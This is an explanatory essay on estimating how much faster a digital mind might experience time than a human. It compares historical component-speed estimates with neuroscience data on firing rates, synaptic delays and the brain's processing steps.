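# Estimating subjective speed ratios between digital and biological minds

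## What a subjective speed ratio compares

A subjective speed ratio is the time a digital mind experiences divided by the time a human experiences over the same period of clock time. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, if such minds are possible. The ratio interests philosophers and AI researchers because electronic parts switch and pass signals far faster than nerve cells do, so a mind running on them might experience much more time in a day than a person does. Published estimates of the ratio range from about one to many millions.

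In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain the idea with a thought experiment about an "upload", a human mind moved onto a computer. Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them finely enough to map the nerve cells and their connections. They combine the map with a theory of how each type of cell behaves, then run the resulting model on a computer. Suppose that the upload is conscious, watches a room through a video camera, and runs a thousand times faster than the original brain. Somebody in the room drops a coffee mug. While the mug falls, the upload finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails. For each second on the clock, the upload experiences 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

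The arithmetic is roughly right. A mug that slides off a table 75 centimetres high lands after about 0.4 seconds, which gives the upload six or seven minutes, enough for the last page of the paper and some short emails. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which the speed is higher, at 10,000 times, and a teacup sinks towards the carpet over several hours. Several hours is too long. The cup would take a little over an hour to fall from the same table, and even two hours would need a drop of about two and a half metres.

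### Two ratios

"A thousand times faster" can mean two things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The **processing speed ratio** is the brain's time for a mental operation divided by the machine's time for the same operation. If a brain needed 100 milliseconds to recognise a word and a machine needed 1 millisecond, the ratio would be 100. If people could agree on what counts as the same operation, they could measure the ratio by timing both precisely enough.

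The **subjective speed ratio** is the time a digital mind experiences divided by the time a human experiences over the same interval of wall-clock time (time measured by an outside clock). A stopwatch can't measure this ratio directly because it compares experienced time.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky infer the ratio of experienced time directly from the ratio of processing speeds: run the program faster, and the outside world will appear to the upload to slow down. This inference needs an argument, even though the fast run goes through the same states in the same order as a slow one. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that physical time plays no role in models of digital computation, which represent time as a number of steps, regardless of how long each step takes. The paper quotes questions from Derek Shiller, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, about what happens if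 somebody pauses a computation midway through an experience and restarts it 1,000 years later. Does the experience stretch over the gap, or does the subject feel nothing during it? Someone who thinks the subject feels nothing can hold that the number of steps determines the amount of experience, in which case the processing ratio carries over to experienced time. But if the experience stretches, physical time also matters, and the number of steps is not enough to determine experienced time.

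Nor is subjective time the same as a person's impression of time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention someone who believes it is one o'clock when it is in fact a quarter past two, and someone whose thoughts race on a stimulant. Neither, they think, is a case of a mind running at a different rate, because the basic computations in the brain probably go on at about their usual speed. Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, draws a related line between judged duration, which is a belief about how much time has passed, and felt duration, which is the conscious experience of time passing at some rate. A person in pain for six minutes who believes it was five has still had six minutes of pain. Mogensen adds that a mind perceiving the world in its normal way would find time neither fast nor slow, and this goes for an upload too. A fast upload could not settle its own ratio by introspection; it would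 have to look at a clock outside. (Whether subjective duration is also what counts morally, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose, is a separate matter.)

### Ratios as lived time

Once somebody has a subjective speed ratio, turning it into lived time takes one multiplication: subjective time equals the ratio times wall-clock time.

| Subjective speed ratio | One wall-clock second holds | One wall-clock day holds | One subjective year takes |
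|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 seconds | 14 minutes | 100 years |
| 1 | 1 second | 1 day | 1 year |
| 100 | 1.7 minutes | 100 days | 3.7 days |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 2.7 years | 8.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 27 years | 53 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 2,700 years | 32 seconds |

At a ratio of a million, a thousand subjective years pass in just under nine hours. Bostrom and Yudkowsky round down, giving 31 seconds for a subjective year and eight and a half hours for a millennium.

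The ratio can also fall below 1. A digital mind running on slow hardware might experience only 15 minutes while a human experiences a day.

At high ratios, everything outside the computer seems slow to the digital mind. At a ratio of 1,000, if a human colleague takes ten seconds to answer a question, the digital mind experiences a wait of almost three hours. The table also assumes that the program runs without a break. If its owner switches it off for half of every day, its ratio over the whole day is half its ratio while running, so anyone giving an estimate has to specify which ratio they mean.

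### Neurons and chips

Estimating the ratio takes a few facts about the parts on each side.

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its fast signals. *Communication Networks in the Brain* explains that a neuron receives chemical input through thin branches called dendrites and sends signals out through another branch, the axon or nerve fibre. Each signal is a **spike**, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels down the fibre. It is produced when channels in the cell's membrane open and charged atoms flow through. The **conduction velocity** is the speed at which the spike travels.

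At the end of the fibre, the pulse usually meets a gap, at a junction called a synapse. *The Principles of Nerve Cell Communication* describes how the signal crosses it: the pulse lets calcium into the tip of the fibre, which triggers the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that binds to receptors on the next cell. Some receptors are themselves channels and produce a quick, brief response. Others act through a chain of chemical reactions inside the receiving cell, and their effects are slower and last longer. So there are several correct answers to how long a neuron takes, depending on which event one times, and much of the disagreement between published estimates comes from this choice.

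Computer chips are built from transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. A processor contains billions of them, and a regular timing signal keeps them in step. One tick of that signal is a **clock cycle**. On an ordinary desktop processor a cycle lasts 0.3 to 0.5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so two or three million cycles fit inside one spike. Comparisons like this lead Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, to expect digital minds to be at least thousands of times faster than humans.

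A processor does little in one cycle. Adding two numbers may take one cycle or several, depending on the processor. If the numbers are not already on the chip, the processor must fetch them from main memory, which takes roughly 15 to 30 nanoseconds, or 30 to 100 cycles, and it may sit idle while it waits. A program that reproduces a brain must fetch an enormous quantity of numbers, because it has to track the state of every neuron and the strength of every synapse.

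### Latency and throughput

A bakery illustrates why it matters which kind of speed one compares. To make a loaf, the baker mixes the dough, lets it rise, shapes it, lets it rise again and bakes it, which takes five hours in all. This is the **latency**, the time from the start of one operation to its result. If the bakery always has 200 loaves in progress, it finishes 40 an hour. This is its **throughput**, the work finished per unit of time, counting everything that happens in parallel. If the owner doubles the ovens and the staff, throughput doubles, but each loaf still takes five hours.

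The customer has to wait because each step needs the result of the one before. For example, the baker can't bake the dough before mixing it. The number of steps that must happen in sequence is the **serial depth** of the job, which here is five. The latency is the serial depth multiplied by the average time per step, so to get the loaf out sooner, the baker must shorten a step or skip one.

Subjective speed ratios compare latencies. Billions of neurons in the brain work in parallel, but a train of thought also has serial depth, since one neuron has to fire before the next can respond to it. Computers also do some work in parallel and some in sequence. Extra chips speed up a single digital mind only to the extent that they can divide the work within each step. Beyond that, they allow more minds or larger ones. A data centre that ran a million digital minds at human speed would produce a million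 subjective years every year, but each mind's subjective speed ratio would still be 1.

Suppose a program simulates a brain in steps of one millisecond, and the machine needs 100,000 consecutive clock cycles to compute each step. If each cycle takes half a nanosecond, a step takes 50 microseconds (millionths of a second) to compute. The processing speed ratio is then 20, even though a clock cycle is two million times shorter than the simulated millisecond.

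### What counts as the same operation

All of this assumes that digital minds are possible, which nobody has yet shown. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) calls them largely hypothetical for now. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked experts for the probability that the first digital mind will exist before 2040, and the median answer was 40%.

The two works use the term slightly differently. Shiller defines it by outward traits, such as consistent goals, a stable personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether the systems experience anything. Caviola and Saad require conscious experience. A subjective speed ratio needs the stricter meaning. A system with all of Shiller's traits but no experience could have a very high processing speed ratio, but there would be no experienced time from which to calculate a subjective speed ratio.

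The kind of digital mind also matters a great deal. An **emulation**, such as the upload with the newspaper, reproduces the internal dynamics of a particular brain at a chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts this with a simulation, which matches what a system does without necessarily reproducing how it does it. Its example of a simulation is a language model (a program that learns to produce text) trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

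An emulation by definition reproduces operations in the brain, so one can time a neuron firing in the brain and its counterpart firing in the program, then divide one time by the other. People can still disagree about how much detail to emulate, since a model that tracks the chemistry inside each cell must compute far more than one that tracks only spikes. According to the report's online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, even a minimal emulation has to operate at the timescale of spikes. No one has a human emulation to test. Zanichelli and colleagues find meaningful progress only in small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly, and describe the work on mice and humans as proof of concept.

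In an AI of another design, such as the diary model, nothing corresponds to a particular neuron firing, so the person making the estimate has to pick a task that both the human and the machine can do, such as writing a paragraph, and time that. Another task may give a very different ratio, and it is hard to see what would make one of them the right one. Mogensen has a deeper worry, that amounts of conscious thinking may have no common unit across very different minds. Comparing them could be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. These problems matter in practice because most of Caviola and Saad's experts expect the first digital mind to be a machine-learning system, which learns from data, and that is usually the harder case.

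### The steps of an estimate

1. Choose an event in the brain and find out how long it takes.
2. Time the machine on the same work, counting the steps that must run in sequence.
3. Add the delays while signals travel, in the brain and in the machine.
4. Check that computing power, memory and energy allow the machine to run at that speed.
5. Compare the result with systems that already run, such as brain simulations and language models.
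6. Argue from processing speed to experienced time.
7. Change each assumption in turn and see how far the answer moves.

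## First estimates from switching rates

The quickest way to get a speed ratio is to divide the rate at which an electronic part switches by the rate at which a neuron fires. In a well-known example, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) puts a neuron's peak firing rate at about 200 hertz (events per second) and a modern microprocessor's clock rate at about 2 gigahertz (2 billion hertz), which gives a ratio of about ten million.

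The method needs only two numbers and no theory of how the brain works. Authors have used it for different purposes since the vacuum-tube era, and most claimed less than the size of the resulting ratio suggests.

### Vacuum tubes and nerve cells

Alan Turing used a ratio of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed the imitation game, a test of whether a machine can pass for a human in typed conversation. Turing thought the main obstacle was programming, and that the machines of the day were probably fast enough already. He wrote that the computer parts analogous to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He gave no rates, but a tube that switched in a microsecond and a neuron that took a millisecond would produce his figure. Turing called this a "margin of safety" that could cover losses of speed elsewhere. In other words, he expected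 a machine to use up much of its advantage just to keep pace with a person.

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist who had helped devise the first mathematical model of a neural network, also estimated that nerve cells were about a thousandth as fast as vacuum tubes, though faster than electromagnetic relays.

In *The Computer and the Brain*, published unfinished in 1958 after his death, John von Neumann described two ways to time a neuron. It responds to an incoming pulse within a few ten-thousandths of a second, but it needs about 15 milliseconds to recover before it can respond normally to another. Von Neumann considered the longer time more significant for a part of a computing machine, because it determines how soon the neuron is ready for its next normal operation. The times he gave for tubes and transistors, between 0.1 and 1 microsecond, also included recovery. Working in round powers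 of ten, he estimated that they were 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than neurons. If he had used the neuron's response time instead, he would have got somewhere between 150 and 3,000, a range that includes Turing's figure of 1,000.

Von Neumann was interested in how much smaller neurons were than tubes or transistors, and how much less energy they used. Both differed by a factor of 100 million to a billion. For the same volume or power, a brain could therefore perform about 10,000 times as many elementary actions per second as a machine. He inferred that an efficient brain would do many things at once, while an efficient computer would do them mostly one after another, but he drew no conclusion about fast minds. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) says that a computer of his design, built from parts as slow as neurons, would need eons for calculations that the brain performs routinely.

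Von Neumann also expected electronic parts to reach 1 to 10 nanoseconds within a decade. Using those times in his division gives a ratio of one million to ten million, so his method could already have produced Bostrom's figure in the 1950s.

### From components to minds

K. Eric Drexler applied the comparison to whole minds in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about nanotechnology. He wrote that a synapse responds in thousandths of a second and that experimental electronic switches responded a hundred million times faster. He estimated that a brain-like electronic device would be only about a million times faster than a brain, because signals also have to travel between the parts, and he gave electronics a smaller advantage there, of about a million. He called the comparison crude, but it is still a forecast of how such devices will perform if somebody builds them.

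Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more guarded claim in a 2006 draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published in 2008. He noted that the fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times per second, that nerve signals travel at a tiny fraction of the speed of light, and that synapses use more than a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy for such an operation. He argued that it would be physically possible to build a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one, without making it smaller or colder. This is a much weaker claim than a prediction that someone will build one. The speedup would also require very fast hardware. A million times 1,000 events per second is one event per nanosecond, so the machine would have to do everything a neuron does between two spikes in the time a desktop processor takes to run two or three cycles.

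Bostrom's ratio of ten million compares the speeds of components. He used it to explain why the brain, which cannot perform much more than a hundred sequential operations in a second, has to work in parallel. The mind he describes watching a teacup fall, in the same book, runs only 10,000 times faster than a human one, a thousandth of the component ratio.

In *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (Nautilus, 2018), the Stanford neurobiologist Liqun Luo reached the same figure as Bostrom, concluding that the brain's basic operations are ten million times slower than a computer's. A personal computer performs about 10 billion additions per second, while a neuron fires at most about 1,000 times per second and the fastest transmission across a chemical synapse takes about a millisecond. Most of the essay explains why the brain's calculations are nevertheless quick. A tennis player, for example,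 can track a 160-mile-per-hour serve, move into position and return it within a few hundred milliseconds.

| Author | Neuron | Electronics | Stated ratio | Division redone | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | no figure | no figure | about 1,000 | not possible | components, as a safety margin |
| McCulloch | up to 200 pulses per second | no figure | about 1,000 | not possible | components |
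| Von Neumann | 15 milliseconds | 0.1 to 1 microsecond | 10,000 to 100,000 | 15,000 to 150,000 | components |
| Drexler | about 1 millisecond | 100 million times faster | 100 million for switches, 1 million for the device | implies a switch of 10 picoseconds | forecast |
| Yudkowsky | 1,000 spikes per second | no figure | 1 million | implies one event per nanosecond | physical possibility |
| Bostrom | 200 spikes per second | 2 billion cycles per second | 10 million | 10 million | components |
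| Luo | 1,000 spikes per second | 10 billion additions per second | 10 million | 10 million | components |

Bostrom and Luo agree by coincidence. Luo's speeds for the neuron and the computer are both five times higher than Bostrom's, so the differences cancel in the ratio. Dividing Bostrom's computer speed by Luo's neuron speed gives 2 million, while dividing Luo's computer speed by Bostrom's neuron speed gives 50 million.

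Luo also divides the processor's total throughput by the rate of a single neuron. A desktop processor ticks two or three billion times per second, so it can reach Luo's 10 billion additions per second only by doing several at once. If the comparison counts the processor's parallel work, it should count the brain's too.

### What the division assumes

Using a ratio of parts as the processing speed ratio for a whole mind assumes that the electronic and biological events do equal work. The estimates also use different electronic events. Drexler timed a switch, Bostrom a clock cycle, and Luo an addition, which takes many switches. None of these does what a neuron does. According to Luo, a typical mammalian neuron collects input from about 1,000 others. If a processor had to add 1,000 numbers to reproduce one neuron's response, at one addition per cycle, Bostrom's ratio would fall from ten million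 to 10,000.

A machine with enough adders could add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. That would bring the ratio back up to a million. But a neuron probably does more than add. Its dendrites can detect inputs that arrive almost together, and some of them amplify signals. Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024), in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, describe the "neuron" of an artificial network as a mathematical function much simpler than the living cell. In the pyramidal cells of the cortex, for example, separate groups of dendrites handle signals coming forward from earlier stages of processing and signals coming back from later ones. Nobody knows how much of this a digital mind would have to reproduce. Some of it may be upkeep that only a living cell needs.

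Dividing the two rates also assumes that firing limits the brain's speed and switching limits the machine's. Luo notes in a footnote that the estimate depends on spikes and synapses setting the brain's pace, and lists exceptions. Some neurons communicate without spikes through direct electrical connections, and some events inside dendrites are local. Both can be faster than the one-millisecond limit. If the brain's important steps took a tenth of a millisecond, Luo's ratio would fall from ten million to one million. If the processor waits 100 cycles for a number from memory before each step, Bostrom's ratio falls to 100,000.

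Finally, the machine needs enough parts to work in parallel as the brain does. Von Neumann counted at most about 30,000 active parts in a large computer and about ten billion neurons in a brain, so each part would have had to do the work of more than 300,000 neurons, one after another. Since the parts were at most 100,000 times faster than neurons, the machine would have run at least three times slower than the brain, even if one switching action could replace one neural response.

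Modern chips have far more parts, but the problem remains. A comment under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post on an online forum, works through an example with Nvidia's H100 AI chip and OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5. The chip runs at 1.755 gigahertz, about 1.8 million times faster than a brain that works at 1,000 steps per second. To use all that speed, the commenter gives every weight in the model (each of the numbers it has learned) its own circuit for multiplying and adding. One H100 has roughly 564,000 such circuits, so the design needs about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. On a single chip, each circuit would have to handle about 310,000 weights one after another, which would shrink the advantage from 1.8 million to about six. This estimate leaves out the time spent waiting for memory, and it leaves open whether one pass through a language model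 does the same work as one step in a brain.

### Peak rates and average rates

All the neural figures in the table describe a neuron working at or near its limit, but most neurons spend most of their time well below it. McCulloch put the usual rate nearer 20 pulses per second than 200, and later estimates are lower still. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* gives a best guess of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second for an average neuron in the human brain. It explains that experimenters tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, which may be around 90% of all neurons, so many published averages are probably about ten times too high. A separate AI Impacts estimate, based on the energy that the human neocortex consumes, is about 0.16 spikes per second for neurons there.

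With Bostrom's 2-gigahertz clock, the choice of firing rate changes the ratio enormously.

| Firing rate used | Spikes per second | Ratio to a 2 GHz clock |
|---|---|---|
| Luo's maximum | 1,000 | 2 million |
| Bostrom's peak | 200 | 10 million |
| McCulloch's usual rate | 20 | 100 million |
| AI Impacts, top of the range | 2 | 1 billion |
| AI Impacts, from energy use in the neocortex | 0.16 | 12.5 billion |
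| AI Impacts, bottom of the range | 0.1 | 20 billion |

Using the average firing rate of neurons instead of Bostrom's peak rate multiplies the estimated speed ratio by between 100 and 2,000, although neither the brain nor the chip has changed.

A neuron's average firing rate is the wrong number for a speed ratio because it reflects how often something triggers the neuron, not how quickly the neuron responds. A neuron that fires once every six seconds does not need six seconds to respond, just as a smoke alarm that goes off once a year does not take a year to detect smoke. Average rates are a useful starting point for estimating throughput, or how much computing a brain does. At 0.1 to 2 spikes per second each, the brain's 86 billion neurons produce roughly 9 billion to 170 billion spikes per second.

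The peak rate is a better basis for a speed ratio, but it measures how soon a neuron can fire again. Thought advances when the next neuron responds, which can happen before the previous one has recovered. On von Neumann's figures, the response takes only one or two per cent of the full cycle, so using the response time instead of the cycle time would cut his ratio by a factor of 50 to 100.

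## Choosing the brain's time step

Von Neumann's response time of a few ten-thousandths of a second is among the shortest anyone has proposed. The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em* (2016), that real neurons usually seem to need at least 20 milliseconds to react. Both figures are for a neuron responding to input, but they are measurements of different events and differ by a factor of 50 or more. Several other events could also be used as the time step, including the interval between spikes, the charging of a cell's membrane and the cycle of a brain rhythm.

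### How often cortical neurons fire

Neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, fire well below Luo's limit of 1,000 spikes per second. Lennie notes in *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003) that when monkeys perform a task, the cortical neurons involved can, at least briefly, reach 100 spikes per second, or one every 10 milliseconds.

Average firing rates vary between recordings. AI Impacts reports recordings from visual cortex that average 3 to 4 spikes per second in cats and 14 to 18 in macaques. Recordings are also biased towards busy neurons. Estimates based on energy use can avoid this bias, since every spike uses energy and physiologists can measure how much energy the brain uses.

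Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, added up these costs for rodents in molecules of ATP, the fuel that cells run on. They attributed 47% of the signalling energy to spikes and 34% to the effects of the transmitter glutamate on receiving cells. The firing rate of 4 spikes per second that people sometimes take from this work was an input to the energy calculation. According to BioNumbers' *ATP usage on signaling in rodents*, Attwell and Laughlin used 4 as the upper value of the mean rate.

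Lennie reversed the calculation for humans, estimating the firing rate from the energy available. The cortex burns enough glucose to make about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute, and the pumps that move charged atoms across cell membranes use about half of them. Most of that half keeps the cells at their resting voltage, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules per minute for spikes. At 2.2 billion molecules per spike and 19 billion neurons, that is enough for each neuron to average 0.16 spikes per second, or one every six seconds. When Lennie chose extreme values that all lowered the energy needed per spike or raised the energy available, the average rose only to 0.94 spikes per second.

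Newer measurements slightly raise the estimated average firing rate. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that a spike lets in only 25% more sodium than the theoretical minimum, so older budgets overstated the energy it uses. But sending the pulse through the cell accounts for only about 39% of the energy Lennie attributes to each spike. Even if sending it took no energy, the estimated average would stay below 0.3 spikes per second.

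Few neurons fire at the average rate. Lennie counts 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds as a strong signal, and the energy supply allows only one cortical neuron in 312 to send such a signal at any moment. The average therefore combines a few neurons that fire every 20 milliseconds with many that are nearly silent.

### Why a firing rate is not a clock

Neurons have no shared clock like a processor's, so a group of them can respond in less time than the interval between one neuron's spikes.

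Suppose 100 neurons indicate the brightness of a light, each firing at 50 spikes per second. Each one fires about every 20 milliseconds, but they fire at different moments, so together they produce 5,000 spikes per second, or about 10 every 2 milliseconds. If the light brightens and the rate doubles, a cell that receives input from all of them gets about 20 spikes in the next 2 milliseconds. Random variation would rarely produce that many, so the group can signal the change in a tenth of the time between one member's spikes. (This assumes that the neurons vary independently. Real ones share some of their fluctuations, which makes the group slower.)

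A neuron's silence also carries information. If one of these neurons normally fires five times in 100 milliseconds and then doesn't fire for 100 milliseconds, the light has probably gone out. A method that counts only spikes would miss this.

A spike's timing can also be much finer than the gap between spikes. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, cite evidence that a single optic nerve fibre can mark the arrival of its preferred visual feature to within 1 millisecond. They also put the average rate of such fibres at about 50 spikes per second under strong stimulation, so the timing is about 20 times finer than the average interval of 20 milliseconds.

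Researchers disagree about how much of this precision survives in the cortex. Mazurek and Shadlen (2002) point out that the number and timing of a cortical neuron's spikes vary substantially when an experimenter repeats the same stimulus, and that averaging over many neurons is one way to recover a reliable signal. Zheng and Meister reply that some of this apparent noise is a reliable signal about things the experimenter doesn't control. An emulation has to reproduce exact spike times if they carry information that the brain uses, but a coarser time step may be enough if only the average activity of a group of neurons matters.

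### From one spike to the next

Neural circuits can compute a lot in a few of Luo's one-millisecond synaptic steps. Luo writes in Nautilus that by the time signals have crossed two or three synapses in the retina, its circuits have computed a tennis ball's location, direction and speed.

A signal crossing a synapse changes the receiving cell's voltage only slightly. The cell fires when its voltage reaches a threshold, and its membrane takes time to charge. The **membrane time constant**, written τ, is the membrane's electrical resistance multiplied by its capacity to store charge. After a steady input begins, the voltage moves about 63% of the way to its final level in a time τ. In the main neurons of the cortex, τ is typically 10 to 20 milliseconds.

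It is tempting to use τ as the neuron's response time. In the simplest model of a neuron, though, the time to the first spike is

t = τ ln( V / (V − θ) )

where V is the rise in voltage that the input would eventually produce and θ is the rise that triggers a spike. Take τ as 20 milliseconds. An input 10% stronger than necessary produces a spike after 48 milliseconds, one twice as strong as necessary after 14, and one five times as strong after 4.5. The same cell can therefore be ten times faster or slower depending on its input. The constant itself also changes. In a working brain, constant input opens channels in the membrane, which lowers its resistance and shortens τ.

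Hanson's 20 milliseconds falls within this range. His source is Martin Tovée's 1994 review of the speed of visual processing, *How Fast Is the Speed of Thought?* Tovée and the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls had recorded neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys looking at faces, and found that 20 to 50 milliseconds of a neuron's firing held a large part of the information about the face that a much longer recording would give. This is good evidence that a stage of visual processing can do useful work in 20 milliseconds. It doesn't show that a neuron needs that long to react, and a strong input can make one fire much sooner.

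Brain rhythms look most like a clock. Large groups of neurons become more and less active together, about 8 to 12 times per second in the alpha rhythm and roughly 30 to 80 times in the gamma rhythm, so one cycle lasts about 100 milliseconds in alpha and 12 to 33 in gamma. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes how mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution while alpha and other rhythms kept similar frequencies, perhaps because a few thick, fast fibres make up for the longer distances. It also cites the neuroscientist György Buzsáki's suggestion that muscles may set these frequencies, because the proteins that contract them differ little between mammals and commands from the brain therefore have to arrive within similar windows of time.

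Even so, a rhythm only makes spikes more likely at some moments. Neurons still fire between the peaks, and the brain has several rhythms at once, so there is no obvious reason to pick one as the time step.

### Counting steps from behaviour

Another approach is to count how many neural steps fit into the time a person takes to do a task. In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued that a neuron's basic operation takes a few milliseconds, while people recognise things and respond to them in a few hundred. At 5 milliseconds per step, the brain must complete a half-second task in about 100 consecutive steps or fewer.

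Feldman and Ballard wanted to rule out theories of the mind that resembled ordinary computer programs, which may run through millions of instructions in sequence to recognise an object. A brain with only 100 serial steps available has to do a huge amount in parallel at each one.

Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot tightened the limit for vision in *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System* (1996). Fifteen people held down a button while photographs they had never seen appeared on a screen for 20 milliseconds each. Half contained an animal. Participants had to let go of the button if they saw an animal and keep holding it otherwise. They were right 94% of the time, and typically let go about 445 milliseconds after the photograph appeared.

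That time includes the movement of the hand, so the researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. They averaged the recordings for animal photographs and for the other photographs separately. The two averages began to differ about 150 milliseconds after the photograph appeared, most clearly over the front of the head. By then the brain had apparently done enough visual processing to tell the two kinds of picture apart.

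Signals from the eye take roughly 50 of those milliseconds to reach the cortex, leaving about 100 for processing in the cortex. The number of steps that fit in that time depends on how long each step takes.

| Time per step | Steps in 150 ms | Steps in the last 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 | 100 |
| 5 ms | 30 | 20 |
| 10 ms | 15 | 10 |
| 20 ms | 7 | 5 |

Anatomy helps to choose between the rows. A signal crosses roughly ten synapses between the light receptors in the eye and the part of the visual cortex that responds to whole objects. Ten steps in 150 milliseconds allow 15 milliseconds each, including travel along the fibres. At Hanson's minimum of 20 milliseconds per step, the same route would take 200 milliseconds, so his figure is a little too slow for this task. A neuron firing at 100 spikes per second produces only one or two spikes in 15 milliseconds, so the next stage has to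 respond to those first spikes without time to measure a single cell's firing rate.

The early split in the recordings might reflect simple differences between animal photographs and others, such as colour and texture, rather than recognition. Jeffrey Johnson and Bruno Olshausen tested this in *Timecourse of Neural Signatures of Object Recognition* (2003). They found an early signal, at about 135 milliseconds, when the images differed in such simple features. A later signal began between 150 and 300 milliseconds, and its timing varied with how quickly the person responded, as one would expect of recognition. If recognition takes 300 milliseconds, there is time for twice as many steps as in 150 milliseconds, which is still far fewer than the millions in an ordinary program.

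### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister measured the pace of behaviour in a different unit, the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They estimated how many bits people take in or act on per second in various tasks, ignoring differences that don't affect the result, such as how hard a typist hits a key.

An advanced typist produces 120 words per minute, or about 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists are much slower when they copy random letters. In blindfold Rubik's cube contests, the player studies the cube before putting on the blindfold. A record holder memorised one of about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The other tasks in the survey range from about 5 bits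 per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects shown for half a second.

The senses collect far more information than people act on. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone, a light receptor used for colour vision, transmits about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye transmit about 1.6 gigabits per second. People use about 10 bits per second to control what they do, roughly a hundred-millionth of that input.

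Ten bits per second is a throughput, equal to the number of choices per second multiplied by the bits in each choice. A person who makes one ten-bit choice every second has the same rate as someone who makes ten one-bit choices, so we can't infer from the rate alone that the brain takes ten steps per second, which would make its time step 100 milliseconds.

Processing one bit also takes much longer than one neural step. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes a 1952 experiment in which the psychologist William Hick varied the number of options in a simple choice. Reaction time rose by the same amount each time the number of options doubled, that is, with each extra bit. Zheng and Meister put the rate in experiments of this kind at about 5 bits per second, so each bit adds around 200 milliseconds, enough time for forty of Feldman and Ballard's 5-millisecond steps.

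The typist's latency is also longer than the time between keystrokes. Good typists read several characters ahead, so they may type a letter half a second after seeing it, even though they press a key every 100 milliseconds. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between input and behaviour would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second. Such a person would process 10,000 bits per second but would not finish any single thought sooner.

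*The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second*, a 2025 reply by Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, disputes the figure itself. Sauerbrei had already told The New York Times in 2024 that the estimate leaves out the brain's unconscious control of standing and walking, though he found it convincing for conscious tasks. Meister acknowledges that the survey covers mostly conscious processing, but thinks nobody has yet found a case of much faster unconscious learning or responding (Neith, *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*).

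Jiang notes that someone solving a Rubik's cube may choose a move only a few times per second, but each turn involves fine control of the fingers and constant correction by touch and sight. The method counts this activity only if it changes the choice of move. Jiang also leaves open whether people have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that never shows up in behaviour. Older estimates allow for higher rates of perception, and *The restless brain* puts conscious awareness at 100 bits per second or less. A higher figure would narrow the gap that puzzles Zheng and Meister, but it would still be a measure of throughput.

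### Which step to use

| Candidate | Value | What it times |
|---|---|---|
| Spike timing in the optic nerve | about 1 ms | how precisely a fibre marks an event |
| Fastest chemical synapse | about 1 ms | one cell's signal reaching the next |
| Peak firing in working cortex | 10 ms between spikes | how soon a busy neuron fires again |
| Membrane time constant | 10 to 20 ms | how quickly a cell's voltage changes |
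| Stage of visual processing | about 15 to 20 ms | one stage passing a usable signal to the next |
| Gamma cycle | 12 to 33 ms | groups of neurons becoming active together |
| Alpha cycle | about 100 ms | slower changes in the activity of large groups |
| Recognition at a glance | 150 to 300 ms | a complete visual judgement |
| Average firing in human cortex | about 6 s between spikes | how much activity the energy supply allows |
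| Human behaviour | 10 bits per second | no duration; a throughput |

For an emulation that reproduces spikes, a time step of 1 millisecond is the best starting point. It matches both the delay at the fastest chemical synapses and the precision of spike timing in the optic nerve. A 20-millisecond step would merge spikes that are separate in the brain, and a single update could cover several synaptic delays.

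An emulation that reproduces the electrical changes inside each cell needs a much shorter step, because a spike lasts only about a millisecond and the program has to follow its rise and fall. NEURON, a widely used program for simulating nerve cells, has a default step of 0.025 milliseconds, so it computes 40 steps in the time of one spike. Shorter steps make the emulation run more slowly. If a machine takes 10 microseconds to compute each step, an emulation runs 100 times faster than the brain with 1-millisecond steps, but only 2.5 times faster with 0.025-millisecond steps.

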